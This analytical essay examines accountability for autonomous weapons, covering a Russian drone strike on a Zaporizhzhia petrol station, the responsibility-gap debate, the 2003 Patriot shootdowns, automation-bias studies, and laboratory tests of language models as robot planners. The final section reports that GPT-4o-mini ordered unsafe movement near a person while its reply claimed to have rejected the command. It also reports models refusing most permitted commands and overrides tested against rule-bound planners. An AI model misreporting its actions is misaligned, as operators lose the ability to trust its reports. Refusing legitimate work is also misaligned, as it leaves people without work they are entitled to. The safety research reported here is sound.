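Nvidia, the component maker, is further removed from the strike. It describes the Jetson Orin as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. It says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track it after sale, though resellers stock it widely. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could not try Nvidia. An employee who sold a general-purpose computer without knowing of any attack would lack the purpose required for criminal liability.

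Export control law is more relevant, since it can penalise a seller who ignored signs that a shipment was bound for Russia. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin made in March 2025 in a Russian cruise missile, so the modules were still reaching Russia long after the West restricted such exports. US officials have identified China and Hong Kong as major transit points. That is a good reason to make chip companies check their distributors more carefully, but not to hold Nvidia responsible for the choice of a petrol station as a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a new treaty to impose liability on companies that build unpredictable weapons, which fits the drone's developers better than the maker of its computer.

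Russia's responsibility as a state is the simplest to establish. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if those acts break the rules. The families would not need to name an operator, prove intent or explain the software. Russia also had a duty to review the legality of this new weapon before using it, and there is no public evidence that it did.

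Collecting compensation from Russia is difficult. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, so the families cannot take this strike to the court in Strasbourg. They can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, set up through the Council of Europe, but the register only records claims.

Criminal trials face a similar obstacle. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction because the strike took place in Ukraine, even though Russia is not a party to the Rome Statute. But the court does not hold trials without the accused present, and Russia will not hand anyone over. Ukrainian courts can convict people in their absence. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office cited Article 438 of the Criminal Code, which covers violations of the laws and customs of war, for air strikes in 2025 (*Prosecutors capture the effects of enemy attacks*). Prosecutors also opened a war-crime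 investigation into a drone strike that killed a woman at a petrol station in Kherson region a month before the Zaporizhzhia attack (Ukrinform, *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region*, 2026).

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is said to arise when a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. The best-known argument about weapons is Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007).

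Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because killing people with a weapon nobody will answer for treats them like vermin, as if their deaths needed no justification. He then imagines that a weapon that learns from experience and makes decisions its makers cannot predict does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and he considers who might be responsible.

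The programmers might be responsible if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, the army accepted that risk. Unpredictable choices are also part of what makes the weapon autonomous. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the weapon into battle is the next candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more the weapon's own decisions, rather than the commander's orders, determine whom it attacks, because the commander is then punished for a choice that somebody or something else made.

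The last candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires someone who can suffer. Switching off a weapon or taking it apart would not satisfy the victims' sense of justice. Since none of the candidates can fairly be blamed, the condition is not met, and he concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

The usual reply is that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a person always decides how to program an autonomous weapon and whether to use it, even if nobody controls a particular attack. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of those crimes, and someone who uses it where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians is guilty of an indiscriminate attack. On this view, the commander is to blame for the decision to launch,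 even if the weapon then behaves unexpectedly. Similarly, we blame a driver for taking a car with bad brakes into a crowded street, even though the driver did not choose whom to hit.

This reply weakens as the weapons become more reliable. Launching a drone over a city is reckless if it attacks the wrong object once in ten flights, but many people would call the launch reasonable if it does so once in 10,000. An army that flies 50,000 such missions should still expect about five wrongful attacks, and each commander could honestly say that the risk had been tiny. Better engineering therefore reduces the number of victims but makes it harder to blame anyone for the remaining attacks.

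Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this result but deny that it justifies a ban. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), they argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that governments should regulate its design accordingly. People sometimes die when a well-built bridge fails, and we still build bridges. The comparison is partly right, but the public that uses a bridge also benefits from it, while civilians in an enemy city get nothing in return for the risk.

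On the facts that Ukraine reports, the Zaporizhzhia strike leaves no responsibility gap. People chose a petrol station as the target and sent an explosive to it. The civilian deaths there were a foreseeable result of that decision, whichever tank the software selected. Sparrow's argument does not apply, because it concerns weapons whose decisions displace those of their users, and by his own description this drone decided very little. The reply that whoever launches the weapon is responsible gives the right answer here.

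Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that blame becomes "highly questionable" when a drone flies with no pilot input, because nobody can check what it saw. This is a serious problem of proof, but in this case it affects the drone's last moments far more than the decision to send it there. He also expects that a commander will probably escape prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably and unobserved. He may be right in general, but customers at a petrol station in the afternoon are highly foreseeable victims.

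The accountability gap would appear if the facts were different. Suppose the target had been an army fuel depot outside the city, the attackers had checked it carefully, and thousands of test flights had shown the drone to be reliable, but the software then mistook a gas tank behind a block of flats for one at the depot and the strike killed three residents. Nobody would have meant to attack civilians or taken an unreasonable risk, and Russia could argue that it had broken no rule and owed no compensation. For such cases, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in "War Torts" (2016) that states should have to pay for serious injuries that their autonomous weapons cause unlawfully, even if no individual committed a crime. The families would get compensation and a public finding, but no individual would be held responsible.

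A shell with a faulty fuse could kill the same three residents, though stray shells are easier to predict than the drone's errors. If testing could make those errors as predictable as a shell's, the special problem with autonomy would mostly disappear. Until then, a commander who launches the drone without knowing how it fails takes an unreasonable risk, and the reply to Sparrow applies again.

### What a flight record would have added

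A flight record is a time-stamped log of where an aircraft was, what its sensors measured and what its software did. The material Ukraine describes is closer to a set of instructions. It includes the images the drone was to navigate by and the types of object it was to attack, but the published accounts contain no mention of a log of the flight.

| Record | Question it could settle |
|---|---|
| Mission file with coordinates, target types and the approving officer | Whether someone chose this station, and who |
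| Estimated positions during the flight | Whether the drone was off course before it hit the wall |
| Camera images | Whether people were visible, and for how long |
| Detections with labels and scores | Whether the software had picked anything, and whether it was really a propane tank |
| Steering commands and the aircraft's movements | Whether the software steered into the wall or the aircraft failed to turn |
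| Software version and test results | What the developers and commanders knew about its faults |

The detection log would matter most to the argument about autonomy. An empty log would mean that target selection had not begun and that the three civilians died in a navigation accident during an attack that people had planned. If the log showed that the drone had locked on to a tank and steered straight at it through the corner of a building, the developers would have to explain why they let the drone dive without checking for obstacles. If it showed a high score for a parked car or a group of people, the strike would be the machine error that the headlines described.

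None of this would affect the central charge of attacking a civilian object. For that charge, prosecutors need to know what the commander believed about the station, and the evidence is in orders, messages and reconnaissance pictures. The only part of the drone's memory that could help is the mission file, which might show that the attackers had entered the station's exact position.

An attacker has little reason to fit a recorder, which adds weight and cost to a drone that will probably blow up and which the enemy is most likely to find. Russia seems to have tried to prevent any examination, since Beskrestnov said that one intercepted Molniya carried a separate circuit to detonate it when somebody opened the top cover. The Swedish trial drone transmits its log when it has a link, but a drone without an antenna cannot, so anything it records is still on board when the warhead explodes.

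Records at the launch site would be easier to keep. Before each flight, the ground computer could save the mission file, the software version and the name of the officer who approved the attack, in a form that would reveal any later change. These records would cost almost nothing to make and would survive any crash. But Russia would hold them, so they would help the families only if Russia chose to investigate or some future court could force it to hand them over.

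Ukraine could strengthen its evidence by giving outside specialists an exact copy of the recovered computer's memory, with a record of which drone it came from and who has handled it since. The specialists could then check whether the code picks out propane tanks, and run it on images of the approach to the station to see what it would have steered the drone towards.

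## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of a human veto

Little evidence survived the Zaporizhzhia strike, and Russia did not explain it. Two older cases are much better documented. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It is relevant to autonomous armed robots because its software classified targets and recommended or carried out attacks while people supervised. The supervisors could have stopped both attacks, and official inquiries examined why they did not.

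Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each attack (a human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but it changed course after the 1991 Gulf War, in which ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step.

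### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003 and had just begun its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent a radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

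The symbol came from software that compared the aircraft's flight profile with stored criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the crew faced only Iraq's, and a descending Tornado matched them. The missing IFF reply was one of the criteria, so it did not independently confirm what the screen showed.

Several other safeguards had already failed:

- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed it.
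- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The planners who set the return route had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on false alarms.

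### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to its carrier from central Iraq. A battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which recorded the object as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

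The second report was probably not independent of the first. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Two batteries could therefore agree because the same interference had misled both.

The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a nonexistent missile and hit White's jet.

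The Washington Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary's wording, that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, nobody made a separate decision to fire. Commanders had added a human check, but it depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

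### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The batteries therefore fired at eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

Two of the 11 attacks, or 18 per cent, were wrong. This rate is more relevant to an operator, who deals with alarms, than the rate per sortie. Two wrongful attacks in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, which makes the system look very reliable. A drone searching for a few launchers among thousands of harmless objects has the same base-rate problem. Crews can also easily learn to trust such a system, because a crew that always believed it would usually have been right.

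### What the inquiries changed and whom they blamed

The British inquiry recommended research into IFF faults and closer coordination over the use of airspace. A senior commander also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted better IFF, better sharing of information between air defence systems and more operator control over Patriot.

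The US military punished nobody for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. A military spokeswoman said there would be no disciplinary action over the F/A-18 either. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold them responsible.

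Excusing the crews was reasonable, but other people had known about the problems. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about reliance on automatic mode. Ding places much of the blame on procurement. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence, and soldiers didn't test it until it was too late to change the basic design.

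Ding also argues that accident boards tend to avoid such findings because their members are usually military operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that built the ship's combat system.

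People had predicted the failures behind the Patriot deaths, so the deaths do not show the responsibility gap Sparrow describes, in which a machine's choices are too unpredictable for anyone to be blamed. Trainers, planners, engineers and officials shared responsibility, and the inquiries explained the accidents without imposing consequences on any of them.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the machine, but people may defer to one even without that training. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed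 or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| Experiment | Participants | Decisions to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | Correct identifications at first | Correct after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 135 | 61.9% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online | 423 | 66.7% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

Changing an answer could be reasonable, since participants were only about 55 per cent confident at first and a good adviser would have helped them. But they had no evidence that the robot was a good adviser. It had told them it could be wrong, and nobody told them which answers were correct. The online group still rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

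The robot was also less likely to change the minds of people who had first identified civilians than of those who had first identified enemies, so it was easier to talk people out of killing than into it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures and that later studies should include people with relevant expertise.

People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they rely on it, but more knowledge does not always reduce reliance. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent for those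 with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure reliance rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. About half of those trials offered correct advice, so the estimated rates when the advice was wrong were higher, at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did.

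The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean excessive distrust is far more common than excessive trust, but the counts make this doubtful. Correct advice should have appeared in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the study classes 229 trials as rejections of it, a rate of nearly 90 per cent. That is hard to believe unless the category includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

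Moral advice from a machine may meet more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and people do not always know their own reasons. Someone who distrusts a computer's ethics can also still accept its identification of an aircraft, which is what the Patriot crews had to judge.

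None of these experiments tested a veto in the strict sense. Participants made their own judgement first, and nothing happened until they chose. An operator supervising an automatic weapon may not have formed a judgement before the alarm, and the weapon fires if they do nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act when a system gives no prompt.

### Twenty robots and one operator

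If one operator supervises 20 robots and each needs a decision every two minutes, the operator has 120 ÷ 20 = 6 seconds per decision. If it takes two seconds to work out where a new picture was taken, four remain to decide whether to kill someone. The Patriot crew had about a minute for one decision. At that rate, the operator could supervise only two robots.

Six seconds is also an average. If requests arrive at random, three or more will fall within the same six seconds about 8 per cent of the time, or roughly once every 75 seconds. The extra robots wait if a human is in the loop, but if the human is on the loop and has ten seconds to cancel, some may attack before the operator has looked at the picture.

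The operator would handle 600 requests an hour. If 5 per cent were wrong, 30 would be for mistaken targets. With enough time, the operator might stop 90 per cent of those and let 3 through. If the pace meant the operator stopped only half, 15 would get through. In this illustration, the same operator with the same button would allow five times as many wrongful attacks when rushed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity can make military oversight "more formal than meaningful".

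Too little work also causes problems. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and slow to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to intervene. Giving an operator fewer robots therefore prevents overload but does not guarantee attention.

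### What makes a veto real

An operator can prevent a wrongful attack only if several conditions hold at once. The Patriot cases show how each can fail.

| Condition | What it requires | What happened in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check the target before the last moment when cancelling still works | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute |
| Independent information | Evidence that does not share the software's likely errors | The missing IFF reply had already influenced the classification, and the second battery probably saw the same false track |
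| Training | Practice with false alarms and knowledge of what each mode does | Crews learned to trust the system, and the "ready" order had an effect the officer did not intend |
| Authority to refuse | Permission to hold fire, without punishment for using it reasonably | Crews could hold fire, but their training and commanders encouraged quick engagement |
| A working link | A way to receive information and send an order that reaches the weapon in time | The battery that shot down the Tornado had only an indirect connection to its headquarters |

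Independent information is probably the hardest to provide on a small robot. If the operator sees only the camera image that the vision software used, with a red box drawn around the target, fog or camouflage can mislead both the operator and the software. A second drone looking from another angle would help more than a larger screen. So would asking the operator to identify the object before showing them the software's label, although the experiments suggest that many people would change their answer once they saw it.

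The authority to refuse depends on how the organisation treats refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people whose employers measure them on throughput must be able to override a system without harming their careers. A commander who praises fast approvals and investigates every refusal will get few refusals, regardless of the written rules on human judgement.

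Armies can test whether a veto works by mixing false alarms into realistic exercises without warning the operators. If the operators veto all of 59 false alarms, that is good evidence, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that they would veto at least 95 per cent of similar ones. The result would apply only to that workload and those kinds of error. Hawley writes that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

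### When automation does better

A veto can also stop an attack that should go ahead. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or casualties from the missiles. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, thinks a high degree of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive together, because people could not keep up.

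After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force removed the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm only because no more missiles came. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A human who wrongly vetoed an interception could cause the same result.

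The 2003 figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose operators with more control had stopped half of the two wrongful attacks and, by mistake, one in ten of the nine correct ones. On average, they would have saved one aircraft (0.5 × 2) and let 0.9 missiles through (0.1 × 9). That might be a good exchange if the missile landed in empty desert, but a terrible one if it hit a barracks.

The Vincennes shootdown is the best-known case of hurried people doing worse than their equipment. In July 1988, the ship's crew decided to fire on an airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar. They reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter, but the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing, according to Ding. The crew fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

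Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification, but Ding's account supports only the narrower claim that the altitude data were right. He adds that the display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had argued for this feature during development. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. The case shows that software can have better information than a frightened crew, but not that an automatic Aegis would have held its fire.

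The case for automation is strongest against fast incoming missiles, because waiting can be fatal and a missile's flight usually distinguishes it from civilian objects. Neither reason applies to an armed ground robot looking for people or vehicles. The robot also has no crew to protect, so unless nearby troops are in danger, it can hold fire while its operator takes another minute to decide. A similar delay before the Patriot fired would probably have saved the Tornado's crew.

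## Laboratory tests of language models as robot planners

Unlike Patriot's software, which could act only in the modes its engineers had programmed, a language-model planner can act on an instruction that no engineer foresaw, such as "inspect the tower and come back". Researchers have tested such planners on unarmed drones, humanoid robots and simulated household tasks. The best now complete many missions, but they reply slowly, sometimes break rules in their instructions, and depend on a description of the scene that may be wrong.

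### From an instruction to a flight

Suppose an engineer tells a drone to photograph a radio tower from four sides and return. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, describe an arrangement that would handle the job in five steps:

1. Software assembles the model's input. This includes the engineer's words, the drone's position, and a list of objects that the camera software has detected, each with an estimated location. It also lists the commands the model may use, such as "take off" and "fly to".
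2. The language model writes a complete plan in one reply. It might be to climb to 20 metres, visit four points around the tower, take a picture at each, fly back and land.
3. A checker, separate from the model, compares each movement with fixed limits on altitude and on distance from the take-off point.
4. Another program passes the permitted commands to the autopilot one at a time. If a command fails, this program sends the model a fresh description of the scene and requests a new plan.
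5. The autopilot, which is conventional control software, sets the motor speeds and keeps the drone steady.

Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in simulation but published no success rates. Instructions with explicit numbers produced the most reliable plans, because "take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" translates directly into two commands. Searches for an object could fail if the camera software missed it or could not judge its distance.

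Other designs call the model more often, which leaves less for a person to check in advance.

| Design | What the model produces | When it runs | What a person can check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | A list of commands or a program | Before the mission, and again after a failure | The entire plan |
| One step at a time | The next command | Every few seconds | One command, if the robot waits |
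| Direct control | Movements | Continuously | Only the instruction |

Commercial robots already use such planners. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes the company's four-legged robot Spot picking up shoes and soda cans, directed by a Google model, without a hand-written program for every step. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a later version of the model can also read gauges, which is useful for inspecting factories, and call other software, including models that control movement.

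### Why the model stays out of the fast loop

If a drone's autopilot makes 100 corrections a second, it makes 200 during the two seconds a language model takes to reply. At 20 metres a second, the drone travels 40 metres in that time. If it relied on the model for steering, it could hit a mast before the reply arrived.

Engineers put the language model above the fast control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the model as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller works in milliseconds. If the model does not respond, the controller keeps the last settings it received. The robot may then pursue an outdated goal, as it may when it is set to "continue" after losing its radio link.

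Du and Chan write the model's output as

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. Suppose that changing a setting never changes the controller's output by more than L times as much. The error then disturbs the output by at most L × |δ|, and a good controller can absorb a small disturbance. Du and Chan point out that most systems still lack a formal proof of stability. Even with such a proof, a stable drone can go to the wrong place. If δ is the distance between two towers, it flies smoothly to the wrong one.

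The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that shortening a model's replies by limiting it to a small command language can bring its reply time below half a second. Half a second is still long enough for up to 50 corrections and 10 metres of flight.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, tested language models that make decisions during flight. They gave ten models control of a simulated drone and told each to reach an object, such as a chair or a car. At every step the model received a camera picture and chose to move towards a point, turn, think, or declare that it had arrived. A conventional controller carried out the movements.

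The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4 per cent of 160 runs. When the object was stationary and visible from the start, the model reached it in 87.5 per cent of runs, but when it had to find and follow a moving object, it succeeded in 47.5 per cent. The outdoor objects moved at 0.3 metres a second, roughly a fifth of walking pace. The four leading models took between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per step, and the two fastest models did best with moving objects.

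Delay mattered more in flights with a small real drone, because the video and command links added further delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a visible, stationary object in all five attempts but failed in all ten attempts when the object was moving. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task replied in 0.6 seconds and succeeded in five of ten attempts. These samples are very small, but the pattern matches the simulation.

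The results also support using a large model as a supervisor. In simulated missions with four drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 15 of 30 when it controlled all four directly, and in 28 of 30 when it sent written orders to four copies of a faster model.

### Planning before take-off

*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) used language models to write complete drone programs before takeoff, when a slow reply does no harm. The missions included deliveries, cable inspections and tower inspections. In one simulated mission, the drone had to search 43,200 square metres, inspect any radio towers it found, and return if its battery ran low. Writing a program took less than 200 seconds and cost under 50 cents.

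Given the instruction and little supporting information, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35 per cent of 20 navigation tasks and none of the missions that also required image analysis or other services. Astu and Simmhan then gave leading models a structured description of the commands, the drone, the available analysis software and the site, and the programs succeeded in all 25 runs. When the description contained only the fixed programming and flight rules, the success rate was 8 per cent, so most of the gain came from facts about the particular drone and site.

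The 25 runs covered only five missions, each repeated five times. Even if the runs were independent, a planner with a true success rate of about 89 per cent would have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result also depends on someone supplying correct facts about the site, which is much easier for a radio tower than for a battlefield.

Success rates also depend on what a test counts as the end of the mission. In the drone tests of *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), one GPT model often reached its planned points but failed to land and switch off its motors. It succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs, while a model called GLM succeeded in all of them, a difference the tests would have missed if they had ended at the last planned point.

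*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested planning separately from vision by giving nine models a perfect written description of each scene. The 243 household tasks had an average of 12 hazards each, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.2 per cent of the tasks safely when given safe examples, written guidelines and a chance to revise its plan, but only 35.8 per cent without them. No other model exceeded 65 per cent.

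Those scores are lower than the models' scores for judging one action at a time. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 per cent of unsafe actions in isolation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 96.4 per cent. Much of the gap may be due to small error rates adding up over a long plan. A planner with an independent 96.4 per cent chance of avoiding each of 12 hazards has only a 64 per cent chance of avoiding all of them (0.964¹²), and Claude's best hazard-free rate was 72 per cent. Gemini was also overcautious, wrongly labelling 23 per cent of safe actions as unsafe.

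### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a written plan. This allows fast reactions, but Uysal and colleagues object that such models are hard to explain, restrict and audit. A separate checker can still limit the robot's speed or keep it inside a boundary, but nobody can read the sequence of actions beforehand.

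The models' scores can also fall sharply when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports tests of seven models with and without disturbances. One of them, AVA-VLA, succeeded in 95 per cent of undisturbed tests but only 50 per cent of disturbed ones. CogACT fell from 94 to 58 per cent, so it clearly outperformed AVA-VLA in the disturbed tests despite scoring slightly lower in the undisturbed ones. Blocking part of the view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average. Delaying the models' actions reduced it to about half.

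In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate of a two-armed robot running the model π0.5 by 64 per cent, almost as much as removing the instruction altogether (72 per cent). The success rate of another model, ACT, barely changed, but the researchers suspect that ACT ignored the words. A model that doesn't follow instructions can therefore still pass a test of robustness to wording.

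### Invented facts, varying answers and forgotten instructions

Language models generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. They can therefore produce a plausible statement that is false, or give different answers to the same request. They can also stop following an instruction as a conversation gets longer, even when the instruction is still in their input.

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), of the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, looked for these errors in a safety benchmark for a humanoid robot. They gave four models five written rules. The robot had to move at no more than 30 per cent of full speed when a person was less than one metre away, and stop when the person was less than half a metre away. Other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

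The researchers ran 40 sessions, each with 100 commands that included attempts to override the rules. The model's input contained the full conversation in half the sessions and only recent messages and a summary in the other half.

| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Violations in 500 commands, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
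| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 156 | 51 |

These sessions used text commands and artificial sensor readings. A preliminary rerun with a simulated humanoid gave a similar ranking. In the only spot check on the physical robot, the researchers disconnected the camera and a larger local model correctly withheld movement. The models in the table are also small or old by late 2026 standards. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the best current planners, but the individual errors show what a test needs to look for.

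After a camera reconnected, GPT-4o-mini refused up to eight commands in a row on the ground that the camera was still disconnected. In a more dangerous error, the model ordered movement at 50 per cent speed, well above the limit, with a person 0.6 metres away, while its written reply stated that it had rejected the command. An operator who read only the reply would have believed that the robot was standing still.

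GPT-4o-mini's results also varied greatly between identical sessions. With the full history, its five sessions produced 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations. A tester who ran only one session would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing no violations.

Most of the forgotten instructions were checks that the models skipped. The rules required the model to read the camera status, the distance to the nearest person and the battery level before every movement. Once the battery was low, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes checked only the battery for up to 15 commands in a row, and Gemini did so for up to 12. This did no harm because refusing to move was correct while the battery was low, but it would have mattered if the battery had recovered while a person was standing nearby.

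Shortening the history nearly eliminated the skipped checks for Claude, but it made GPT-4o-mini skip more of them and almost doubled its violations. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini did worse because the shortened history dropped the early exchanges in which it had established a routine of checking every sensor. A developer can't assume that a fix for one planner will make another safer.

A planner can break few rules and still not be useful. Each session included 17 commands where the correct response was to move at the reduced speed. With the full history, Gemini did this 1.8 times on average and refused most of the rest. In the simulation, a larger local model broke no rules but refused 62 per cent of commands outright.

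Local models matter because jamming may cut a robot off from its server. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model replied in a median of 1.3 seconds with no network, compared with 4.4 to 5.9 seconds for the three cloud models, but it broke the rules far more often. Park and colleagues' small drone model shows that training a local model for one job can make it much better at that job. When it commanded other drones, however, it succeeded in only 3.3 per cent of missions.

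### What an independent checker can stop

An independent checker is useful because it does not depend on the model's reasoning. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, describe one that uses distance measurements. It allows a robot to move a distance d only if

l − d ≥ m

in every direction around its path, where l is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and m is a safety margin. If a wall is 3 metres away and the margin is 1 metre, the checker permits a move of 2 metres and blocks one of 2.5. It makes no difference whether the planner forgot the wall or wrote a convincing argument for driving through it.

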